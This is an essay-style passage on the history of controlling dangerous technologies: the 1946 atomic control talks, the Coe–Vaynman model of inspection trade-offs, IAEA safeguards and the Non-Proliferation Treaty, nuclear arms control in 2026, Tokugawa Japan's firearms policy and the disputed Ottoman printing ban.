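At the same time, Congress was deciding who should run atomic energy at home. The army backed the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have given the military a large role. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that favoured civilian control. Truman supported an all-civilian commission in early February in his *Letter to Senator McMahon* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe report that after the spy stories he gave in to the public's preference for a strong military role.

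Truman signed a compromise, the Atomic Energy Act, in August. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which would own the country's bomb material and the plants that made it, with a committee of officers to represent the military. The Act also stopped the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries, including Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Since a later treaty could override these rules, the Act did not block Baruch's plan.

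The fight over the domestic atomic energy bill hurt the negotiations indirectly. Scientists were the strongest supporters of international control, but in 1946 they spent much more effort on the bill than on studying the American plan. Republicans who sided with the military on the bill tended to do the same on international control. The same politics led Truman to choose Baruch, a decision he soon regretted. Baruch received the power to make policy and filled his team with friends who knew little about atomic energy.

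Domestic politics better explains why the American offer was rigid than why the Soviets refused it. A more flexible American negotiator with a united Congress behind him would still have needed Stalin's agreement.

### The problem of inspection

Wallace's remark about the two cards suggests that inspection posed a military risk to the Soviet Union that better politics would not have removed. A survey of Soviet uranium, followed by inspections, would have revealed to the United States where the Soviet mines and plants were. American planners badly lacked this information and had trouble choosing targets. Some American generals, among them Curtis LeMay, argued for using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Wallace told Truman about this view and called it "not only immoral, but stupid". Soviet officials had reason to worry about it. They also doubted that an international agency would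 be neutral, and Skobel'tsyn predicted that it would probably be American in reality.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a general theory of this difficulty. In the model, state B might arm in secret, and state A wants to prevent it. If they make a deal, B stays unarmed and A gives B better terms in their other disputes. If the deal collapses, they resort to war or an arms race, which harms both. Any workable deal has to meet two requirements.

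The *transparency requirement* is that A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B does not try it. Coe and Vaynman write this as

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W_n - V_p) - k$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance that monitoring exposes a secret effort to arm in a given period, $\lambda$ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, and $k$ is its cost. $S$ is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict or an arms race. $W_n$ is B's payoff from a conflict once it is armed, $V_p$ is its payoff if A punishes it, and $\delta$ discounts payoffs that come one period later. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, since the deal ends if A detects the effort or if the new weapons appear. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The inequality therefore sets a minimum for $\tau$.

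The *security requirement* sets a maximum amount of inspection. Inspectors who look for hidden weapons also learn about bases, factories and weaknesses. If they learn enough, A will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal, so B will refuse to let them in. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the payoffs are simpler than those in the model. Let $p$ be the chance that inspectors detect Soviet cheating. Suppose the Soviet Union gains 40 if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if it is caught. It has no incentive to cheat if $10p \ge 40(1-p)$, so $p$ must be at least 0.8. Suppose also that the United States gains 15 by keeping the agreement, or $30p$ by breaking it and using what the inspectors had learned. It will keep the agreement only if $30p \le 15$, so $p$ can be at most 0.5.

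| Chance of detection | Soviet gain from cheating | American gain from breaking the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 65% | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 9 |

At every level of inspection, at least one government does better by breaking the agreement. Suppose that inspections exposed half as much, so that the United States could gain only $15p$. The United States would then keep the agreement at any level of inspection, and both governments would keep it at 80 per cent or above.

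Coe and Vaynman similarly prove that if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, and nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. On this view, the obstacle to arms control is the other military information that inspections reveal. The theory fits the naval treaties between the world wars, when governments limited large warships because spies could count them, so nobody had to admit inspectors. It also fits Iraq after 1991, where Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections that it feared would help the United States overthrow it.

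The Lilienthal board had chosen a fairly good target by this standard. Coe and Vaynman note that plants for making bomb material are usually large, few and hard to disguise, while a government can quickly turn finished material into weapons at any of many military sites. But they also expect inspection to be most dangerous for closed states, which have more to hide, and Stalin's Soviet Union was extremely closed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

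The model does not fully match what happened in 1946. In the model, State A offers concessions elsewhere in exchange for State B's restraint, but Baruch offered no such concessions over Eastern Europe or Germany. The United States also had the bomb already, so the Soviet Union would have needed some assurance about American weapons as well as protection from inspectors.

### Would a better offer have worked?

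The United States could have made a fairer offer by stopping bomb production on the day the uranium survey began, or by accepting the fixed timetable that Wallace wanted. It could also have gone back to the plan that Secretary Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945, which allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. A pause in production would have been a small sacrifice, because the plants could have started up again if the talks failed.

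Some historians think that the United States wasted a chance, or never meant to take one. Wu criticises American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. Others look to the war years. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on control. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". Openness might have lessened Soviet distrust, but probably only a little, because Stalin's spies had already told him about the project.

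A better American offer in 1946 would most likely have failed too. Even Wallace, who wanted to make one, accepted that the Soviet leaders might prefer to stall until they had caught up. The most promising sign of Soviet flexibility, the November concession on inspection, came with a veto. Still, the United States never made an offer that would have tested Stalin's intentions, though it could have done so at little risk. The negotiations therefore did not show whether agreement was possible, and the case that it was impossible rests on what historians know of Stalin.

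Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They blame the problem of inspection and the order of steps, weak support for control in both Washington and Moscow, and confused policymaking. They think clearer and better informed policy would probably not have been enough. Success would have required a very different history, such as one in which the two countries had equal military power or the Soviet Union accepted a junior place in the world. Vladislav Zubok, a historian they cite, has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. More recent theory gives this idea some support, since Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that the uncertainty created by a change of leader can make arms control possible.

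Stalin's determination to have a bomb could have made the talks fail by itself, and so, probably, could the conflict between inspection and Soviet security. Secrecy in Washington, the fight over the Atomic Energy Act and Baruch's vanity mattered less. They reduced an already poor chance of agreement, but governments have reached agreements despite such problems.

### The limits of a single case

This is one episode, and a single large shock might have changed the result, so Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers to pay less attention to the outcome than to how people behaved along the way. Most of their lessons are about that behavior. A frightening new technology, arriving at the end of a terrible war, allowed a government to adopt a plan that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. Hard-headed officials such as Baruch gave the plan credibility with Congress, but their support was shallow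 and vanished when the talks stalled. Scientists shaped the proposals and then lost influence to people closer to the president. Officials who controlled secret information won arguments they should have lost.

These observations come mainly from the American side, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. Historians have written much less about how Soviet leaders made their decisions, so American blunders may look more important than they were.

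## What nuclear controls achieved after 1946

When the 1946 plans failed, governments gave up on international ownership of dangerous plants and settled for a weaker arrangement, in which each country would own its reactors and uranium and inspectors would check that civilian material was not used for weapons. Lilienthal's board had considered and rejected this arrangement, but it has worked better than the board expected. About thirty countries now run nuclear power stations, and nine have nuclear weapons.

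### Atoms for Peace and the first inspectors

After 1946 the United States tried to deny other countries nuclear technology. By the end of 1952 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so American secrecy protected less and less. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an "international atomic energy agency" under the United Nations, in a speech summarised in the University of Vienna's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Speech, 1953*. The nuclear powers would give the agency weapons-grade uranium and other material, which it would distribute for peaceful uses such as farming, according to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993).

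Baruch had wanted working controls before anything else. Eisenhower offered the benefits first and hoped that countries would accept checks in return. The large transfer of bomb material never took place, but countries did accept inspections in exchange for technology. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), by three safeguards specialists, describes how this happened. Countries that exported reactors and fuel were already making buyers promise peaceful use, and some sent their own inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to both promote and control atomic energy, and exporters began to hand their inspections over to it. The agency's first case, in 1959, was a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium.

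These early safeguards covered only items that a country had imported under a promise or had volunteered for inspection. If a government built a second reactor by itself, inspectors had no right to see it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1965 and 1968, and it came into force in 1970. It let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the treaty's nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made that promise at first, because France and China did not join until 1992. The director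 of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, calls the exchange of restraint for disarmament the treaty's "grand bargain" in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty places very unequal obligations on its members. Inspectors check whether countries such as Japan and Brazil keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear powers' promise to disarm has no deadline and no inspectors. The five have let the IAEA into some of their civilian plants, though each chooses which ones and can withdraw them at any time. This inequality probably made the treaty possible. Each superpower could sign in 1968 without giving up a single weapon, whereas control in 1946 would have required each to trust the other with its survival. Both also wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and Moscow was most concerned about West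 Germany.

Two other gaps in the treaty have mattered since. A member can leave with three months' notice. And because the treaty bars only explosives, a member may enrich uranium for submarine engines or stockpile nearly weapons-grade uranium, as long as it declares the material and does not make a bomb.

### India's test and the suppliers

In 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The safeguards agreements of the time barred only "military" uses, so they did not clearly rule out an explosion described as peaceful. Carlson and colleagues report that the IAEA rewrote its standard wording to rule out any nuclear explosive.

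The main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began to meet privately in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published a list of goods they would sell only if the buyer accepted safeguards on them. In 1992 they agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material and added a second list for dual-use goods such as precision machine tools.

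This was denial by a group of suppliers, and it depended on their control of a chokepoint. It raised the cost of a bomb and slowed several programmes. It did not stop Pakistan, where the engineer A. Q. Khan used centrifuge designs he had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s and bought parts from European firms. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so a country outside the group had become a supplier. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main rule, largely because the United States wanted a closer relationship with India.

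### How safeguards work

A member state declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and keeps accounts of it, much as a bank keeps accounts of money. Each plant consists of one or more accounting areas. At the end of a period the operator measures everything in the area and compares the result with the books:

$$\text{MUF} = (B + I - O) - E$$

Here $B$ is the stock at the beginning, $I$ is what came in, $O$ is what went out, and $E$ is the measured stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". It is almost never exactly zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors check the figures with their own measurements and send samples to laboratories. They also put seals on containers and install cameras so they do not have to remeasure everything on each visit.

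Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they must detect the loss. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount with which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in manufacture. The interval between checks depends on how long a government would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already prepared everything else.

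| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
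| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The weak point is in the top two rows, where a government that took separated plutonium the day after an inspection could have finished the bomb parts before the next one. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* adds that the quantities are about eight times what a competent designer would need. Even the Nagasaki bomb, an early and wasteful design, used only about 6 kg of plutonium.

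Losses are also harder to detect at large plants. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that at the largest reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, accounting cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year. Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of its accounts is 1 per cent, or 80 kg. If inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the smallest loss they can detect is about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. Inspectors at these plants therefore have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

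Safeguards work better for ordinary power reactors, whose fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. They have been workable in large part because most countries with nuclear power have reactors but no reprocessing or enrichment plants.

Safeguards can only detect and report violations. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can still block these measures with the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

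### Iraq and the search for undeclared plants

Iraq was a treaty member with full safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been secretly working on uranium enrichment and a bomb design. Earlier inspections had missed this because they checked the accuracy of Iraq's declarations and had no procedure for finding a programme with no obvious link to the declared sites. The IAEA already had the right to demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it did not know where to look.

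The IAEA then set out to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. A state with a protocol reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including mines, research and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of enrichment or reprocessing. Analysts compare the reports and inspection findings with satellite images, trade records and information from other governments.

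These changes restored part of the Lilienthal board's best idea. An undeclared enrichment plant is now a violation whatever its purpose, although inspectors still have to find it.

IAEA safeguards cover some states more fully than others. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states. For many others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. India, Israel and Pakistan admit inspectors only to particular facilities. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* says the IAEA has been unable to apply any safeguards in North Korea since April 2009.

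North Korea is the worst failure of the system, although the inspectors did detect the problem. In the early 1990s they found evidence that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to see two likely waste stores and the government refused, so in 1993 the IAEA's board declared it in breach. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade of warning, but they failed to stop the program through sanctions or negotiations. A war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery.

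### Nine nuclear states, and many more warheads

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 nuclear powers.

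By 1975 there were six or seven nuclear-armed states, depending on whether one counts India after its single test. Kennedy had given his figures while arguing for a treaty, to describe what might happen without one, though people often cite them as a forecast that control proved wrong. They still show that a well-informed government thought rapid spread quite possible. Some of the countries it worried about later started weapons programmes and then gave them up.

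Only ten countries have ever built their own nuclear weapons. One of them, South Africa, built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads and had sent them all to Russia by 1996, but Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so the three countries gave up less than it seems. Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya ended weapons programmes or serious preparations for them.

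The record on the number of weapons is much worse. The United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, the world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, sixteen years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. It then fell steeply, mostly in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. Their estimates for early 2026 are below.

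| Country | First test | Treaty status | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | Recognised nuclear state | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | Recognised nuclear state | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | Recognised nuclear state | 620 |
| France | 1960 | Recognised nuclear state | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Recognised nuclear state | 225 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 |
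| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Left in 2003 | 60 |

Controls have confined nuclear weapons to a few governments but have done far less to limit what those governments build. The total of 12,187 warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that about 9,745 are available for use, some 130 more than a year earlier. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 2025 as the ninth consecutive year of growth in usable weapons.

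### Why so few countries have the bomb

Technical difficulty only partly explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. Libya bought centrifuge parts from Khan but never built a working plant. But Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite being poor, and Germany and Japan could have done so decades ago but did not. Enrichment plants have also become easier to hide, because a centrifuge hall is far smaller than the works at Oak Ridge. Difficulty has become a weaker explanation each decade, yet the number of nuclear states has not risen since 2006.

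Most countries never tried to build nuclear weapons. A bomb is expensive and frightens the neighbours, and few governments face an enemy that only a nuclear weapon would deter. Lack of interest is probably the main reason so few countries have the bomb, but it does not explain why most of the governments on Maas's list were interested and then stopped.

American alliances explain several of these reversals. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from the country. The United States then threatened the alliance and the financing of civilian nuclear power, and South Korea gave way. The United States also made Taiwan shut down suspicious nuclear work in the 1970s and again in 1988. Pressure worked on both governments because they depended on the United States for their defence, but it failed with Israel,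 India and North Korea. The United States eased its pressure on Pakistan in the 1980s because it needed help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. An alliance did not always remove the wish for a bomb, since Britain and France built theirs as American allies. Sweden gave up its plans without belonging to any alliance.

The treaty's own effect is harder to determine. South Africa destroyed its bombs before it joined. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry and set up mutual inspections in 1991, several years before either joined. These governments had already decided against nuclear weapons for other reasons, which is the selection problem that CSIS describes.

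Even so, the treaty probably helped. A government considering the bomb mainly because its neighbour might get one has less reason to start if inspectors are in the neighbour's plants. The treaty also gave Washington a better argument than its own preference when it pressed allies not to build weapons, and it gave opponents of the bomb in countries such as Sweden an international commitment to cite. It seems to have worked best on undecided governments, since those that badly wanted a weapon stayed out, cheated or left.

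If this is right, the low number depends on conditions that can change. SIPRI reports that several European states, including Germany, now want nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones. Ukraine's experience is also discouraging, because it gave up the Soviet warheads in return for assurances from Russia and others, and Russia later invaded it.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

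New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). For the first time in more than fifty years, the two largest arsenals have no binding limits. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the ceilings for another year, but President Donald Trump did not accept and said he wanted a treaty that included China. China replied that its arsenal was "not in the same league" and that three-way talks would be unfair, according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* (2026).

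The three presidents discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) objects that they already take part in such a dialogue, that it has produced nothing tangible since 2010, and that no negotiations have begun.

New START had been weakening for years before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Usable stockpiles also grew while the treaty was in force, because it did not cover China, stored warheads or short-range weapons. Its expiry matters most because the United States and Russia could now load more warheads onto missiles they already have, and because they have lost official data about each other's forces.

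In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their five-yearly review without an agreed document for the third consecutive time. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the deadlocks in 2015 and 2022 were also over a single regional issue, which suggests that the disputes are less about the treaty's basic rules than Viet's words imply. Those rules remain binding without a final document,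 but repeated failure makes it harder for members to agree on anything new, including a response to a state that breaks the rules.

Iran is the more serious test. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in its plants almost every day. Israel and the United States then bombed the main sites, and Iran shut the inspectors out of them. Israel and the United States attacked again in late February 2026, starting a war whose heaviest fighting wound down in April. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). It cannot locate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. They have also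 never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attack (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, 2026). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September.

Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Its enemies reply that a country with no plans for a bomb has little need for uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Both arguments have some force. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this kind of breakdown, in which a state refuses inspection because it expects an enemy to exploit the findings. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings on Iran. The strikes damaged plants that inspectors had been watching and ended the inspections that would have shown what Iran did next.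 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has proposed a gradual return of monitoring. Iran has not ruled out all cooperation, but says that regular inspections cannot resume in the present circumstances.

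## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan and printing in the Ottoman Empire

Historical records do not support the usual accounts of firearms in Tokugawa Japan or printing in the Ottoman Empire, and the two cases, though famous, are not necessarily typical. People who want a precedent for giving up nuclear weapons have often turned to Japan. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, described how a country that had made and used guns on a huge scale returned to the sword for more than two centuries. A Nippon Foundation text recommends the Japanese experience as a model for controlling nuclear weapons, and a question sheet from MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) includes a question about what students can learn from it about saving ourselves from destruction. The Ottoman Empire is usually cited as a warning. In the usual account, its sultans banned the printing press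 in 1485, and the empire fell behind Europe before it allowed printing.

### Guns in the Japanese civil wars

In 1543 a storm drove Portuguese traders to the island of Tanegashima. Its lord bought two of their matchlocks, guns fired with a burning cord, and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text. Japan already had some cruder handguns, but the matchlocks spread fast because the country was in a long civil war. When Japanese armies invaded Korea in 1592, about 30 per cent of their troops carried firearms. In the campaign of 1600 that decided the civil war, one lord fielded 1,200 gunners alongside 850 spearmen and 200 archers.

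In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified the country, ordered villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and firearms. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, draws on the work of Japanese historians to argue that he mainly wanted to stop peasants from carrying the blades that marked out a warrior, rather than to disarm them completely. She points out that the order's second article mentions only swords. The surviving lists of confiscated weapons fit her account. Officials in Kaga province collected 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns.

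The Tokugawa family ruled Japan as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868. From 1607 they tried to concentrate gunmaking in the town of Nagahama. Gunsmiths there needed approval from Edo, now Tokyo, for every order, and could not take their methods to other provinces. The government later paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they had less reason to sell illegally. Around 1625 the town had only 44 gunsmith families, few enough that controlling the supply of guns there looked feasible.

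### Did Japan give up the gun?

Perrin thought that the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, turned against guns because a quickly trained peasant could now kill a master swordsman, and that their government then cut gun production until people stopped using them. In his account, as Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised it, guns disappeared "without ever being officially proscribed". In an afterword, Perrin took the case as proof that people can control technology. The historian Richard Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, doubted that events in a closed feudal country during a long peace could prove anything so general.

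Specialists were harsher. Conrad Totman, a historian of Japan, wrote in his review that "Guns went out of style because war ended" (quoted in the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by lupusyonderboy). That explains why armies stopped using guns, but Perrin was also wrong about how many remained. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, Howell (2009) found that guns were surprisingly common in villages, where farmers used them to frighten or kill the animals that ate their crops. A common estimate is that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation, but Howell thinks the true number could be far higher because the estimate is based on the size of the samurai class.

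Local surveys support him. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had only 200, according to Enomoto. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. She also writes that after a great peasant uprising in 1637–38, in which both sides used firearms, the local lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels. The shogunate then replaced him, and the new lord returned the guns in 1639.

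The samurai kept their guns too. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) describes the use of matchlocks in shoguns' processions, weddings and funerals, and the schools that taught shooting as a martial art.

Perrin's version has survived all this because it is useful to both sides of the gun-control debate. Enomoto finds it in arguments for gun control and in those of David Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate, who says that it took a dictatorship to disarm Japan. She traces modern Japan's strict gun laws to the Allied occupation after 1945. By March 1946 the authorities had used house inspections and the threat of courts martial to confiscate about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting rifles and 898,000 swords. The occupation did roll back weapon ownership, but it was a victorious army acting in a defeated country.

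### Policy, peace and isolation

The Tokugawa shogunate controlled guns mainly by regulating how people used them. In 1610 it threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Later rules let villagers with a licence have guns for hunting or protecting crops. The villages enforced much of this themselves. One refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave his gun to somebody they trusted. Under an unwritten bargain, lords avoided firing on protesting peasants, and peasants brought guns to protests only to make signals. This system of regulated adoption worked fairly well until the nineteenth century, when outlaws began to acquire guns and villagers armed themselves in response.

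It is harder to say why gunmaking declined. The blog post quotes another researcher, Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate, not peace, ended the industry, and did so deliberately. The dates fit neither explanation perfectly. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), a survey of firearms in the period, describes how guns moved from the battlefield to farms and ceremonies, and this new demand kept gunsmiths busy for decades. Gunsmiths in Sakai, another gunmaking town, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 3,883 in 1653, long after the rules of 1607 and the last big campaign of the civil wars in 1615. By 1700 they were making at most about 500 a year. The steepest falls came after the shogunate tightened licensing around Edo in 1657 and extended the rules to the whole country in the 1680s.

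Policy therefore seems to have reduced production, although the Sakai figures exaggerate the effect because village gunsmiths took over some of the trade. Totman is still right about the larger point, since a lord with no war to fight had little reason to buy a thousand muskets. But no one can fully separate peace from policy, because the shoguns kept the peace partly by holding lords' families hostage in Edo and making the lords live there part of the time.

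Japanese guns stopped improving, and this was the most complete change. Flintlocks, which need no burning cord, reached Japan by 1643 but remained curiosities. Isolation made this stagnation safe because no foreign army threatened the country. That safety ended in 1853, when an American squadron under Commodore Perry arrived. The shogunate could not afford to rearm by itself and had to let the lords buy weapons. Some of those lords helped overthrow it in 1868.

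The blog post suggests that Japan's isolation makes the case more relevant to nuclear disarmament, because the world as a whole has no outside rivals either. But Japan had one government, which had just won a civil war and could punish any lord who armed against it. The Tokugawa case is good evidence that such a government can license a common weapon for two centuries and keep people from using it on each other, but it offers little evidence about whether rival governments could do the same.

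### The missing Ottoman decrees

According to the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Turkish, which the Ottomans wrote in Arabic script, in 1485. His son Selim I is said to have renewed the ban in 1515 and made printing punishable by death. Nobody has produced either decree. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) reports that a writer named Mystakidis mentioned one in a Turkish historical journal in 1911. Five years later, another contributor objected that Mystakidis could not have seen it, because the Ottoman archives contain no edicts from before 1553. Most later historians still repeated the story.

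Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the rumour of a ban from early modern Europe to Ottoman writers, who adopted it in the nineteenth century, and then to twentieth-century historians, who turned it into an accepted fact. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that Europeans were looking for an explanation of what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. One early European report, reproduced in Pearse's *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009), mentions no decree. It says the Turks would not print because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed.

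A decree from 1485 could have been lost in the gap in the archives, so Schwartz's search cannot rule it out. But a general ban is very hard to believe. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, with permission, and printed the Torah and secular books in Hebrew type. Armenians had a press in the 1560s. In 1588 the sultan let two Italian merchants import books, and in 1706 Christians in Aleppo began printing in Arabic script.

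Coşgel and colleagues accept the doubts about the decrees but still think that the sultans forbade printing in Arabic script. They cite the absence of Muslim printing in the empire before the 1720s and the wording of the decree that allowed the first Turkish press, under which printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. Neither argument is strong. Low interest in printing could also explain the lack of books, and a licence does not imply an earlier ban. English rulers gave a company of printers a monopoly without first outlawing printing. The Aleppo press also counts against their view, unless the ban applied only to Muslims or only to Turkish.

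### Müteferrika's press

In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III licensed İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born official, and a partner to print in Turkish. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, the sultan listed as many as ten benefits of printing in his decree and expected books to become numerous. But he excluded religious subjects, and a committee of scholars checked the texts. Müteferrika printed his first book in 1729 and had produced only 17 when he fell ill in 1743. Other printers added 16 by the end of the century, for a total of 33 books in about seventy years.

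The sultan allowed the printing of religious books in 1802. Printing grew quickly only after 1831, when the government founded a press for its official newspaper. Six more presses opened in the next decade and published 278 books, 60 of them religious.

### Why Ottoman printing was slow

Low demand explains a good deal of this. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at 2 or 3 per cent as late as 1800, compared with 10 to 30 per cent in western Europe in the sixteenth century. Wages were also lower, so fewer people could afford books. If a ban had been holding back eager readers, Müteferrika should have sold many books once he had his licence. Ayalon calls his press an accident in an environment that was not ready for it. Coşgel and colleagues reply that Bibles sold well in Europe when few people could read, and that printing itself encourages literacy. Their reply has some force because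 the licence did not allow Müteferrika to print religious books. But printing did not boom immediately when that restriction ended, and most of the books printed after 1831 were on non-religious subjects.

Another explanation is that scribes kept the press out of the empire. The scribes' guild in Paris delayed printing there by about twenty years, and the rule against printing religious books would certainly have protected Ottoman scribes. But a guild can block printing for centuries only with the ruler's support, so this explanation depends on what the sultan stood to gain.

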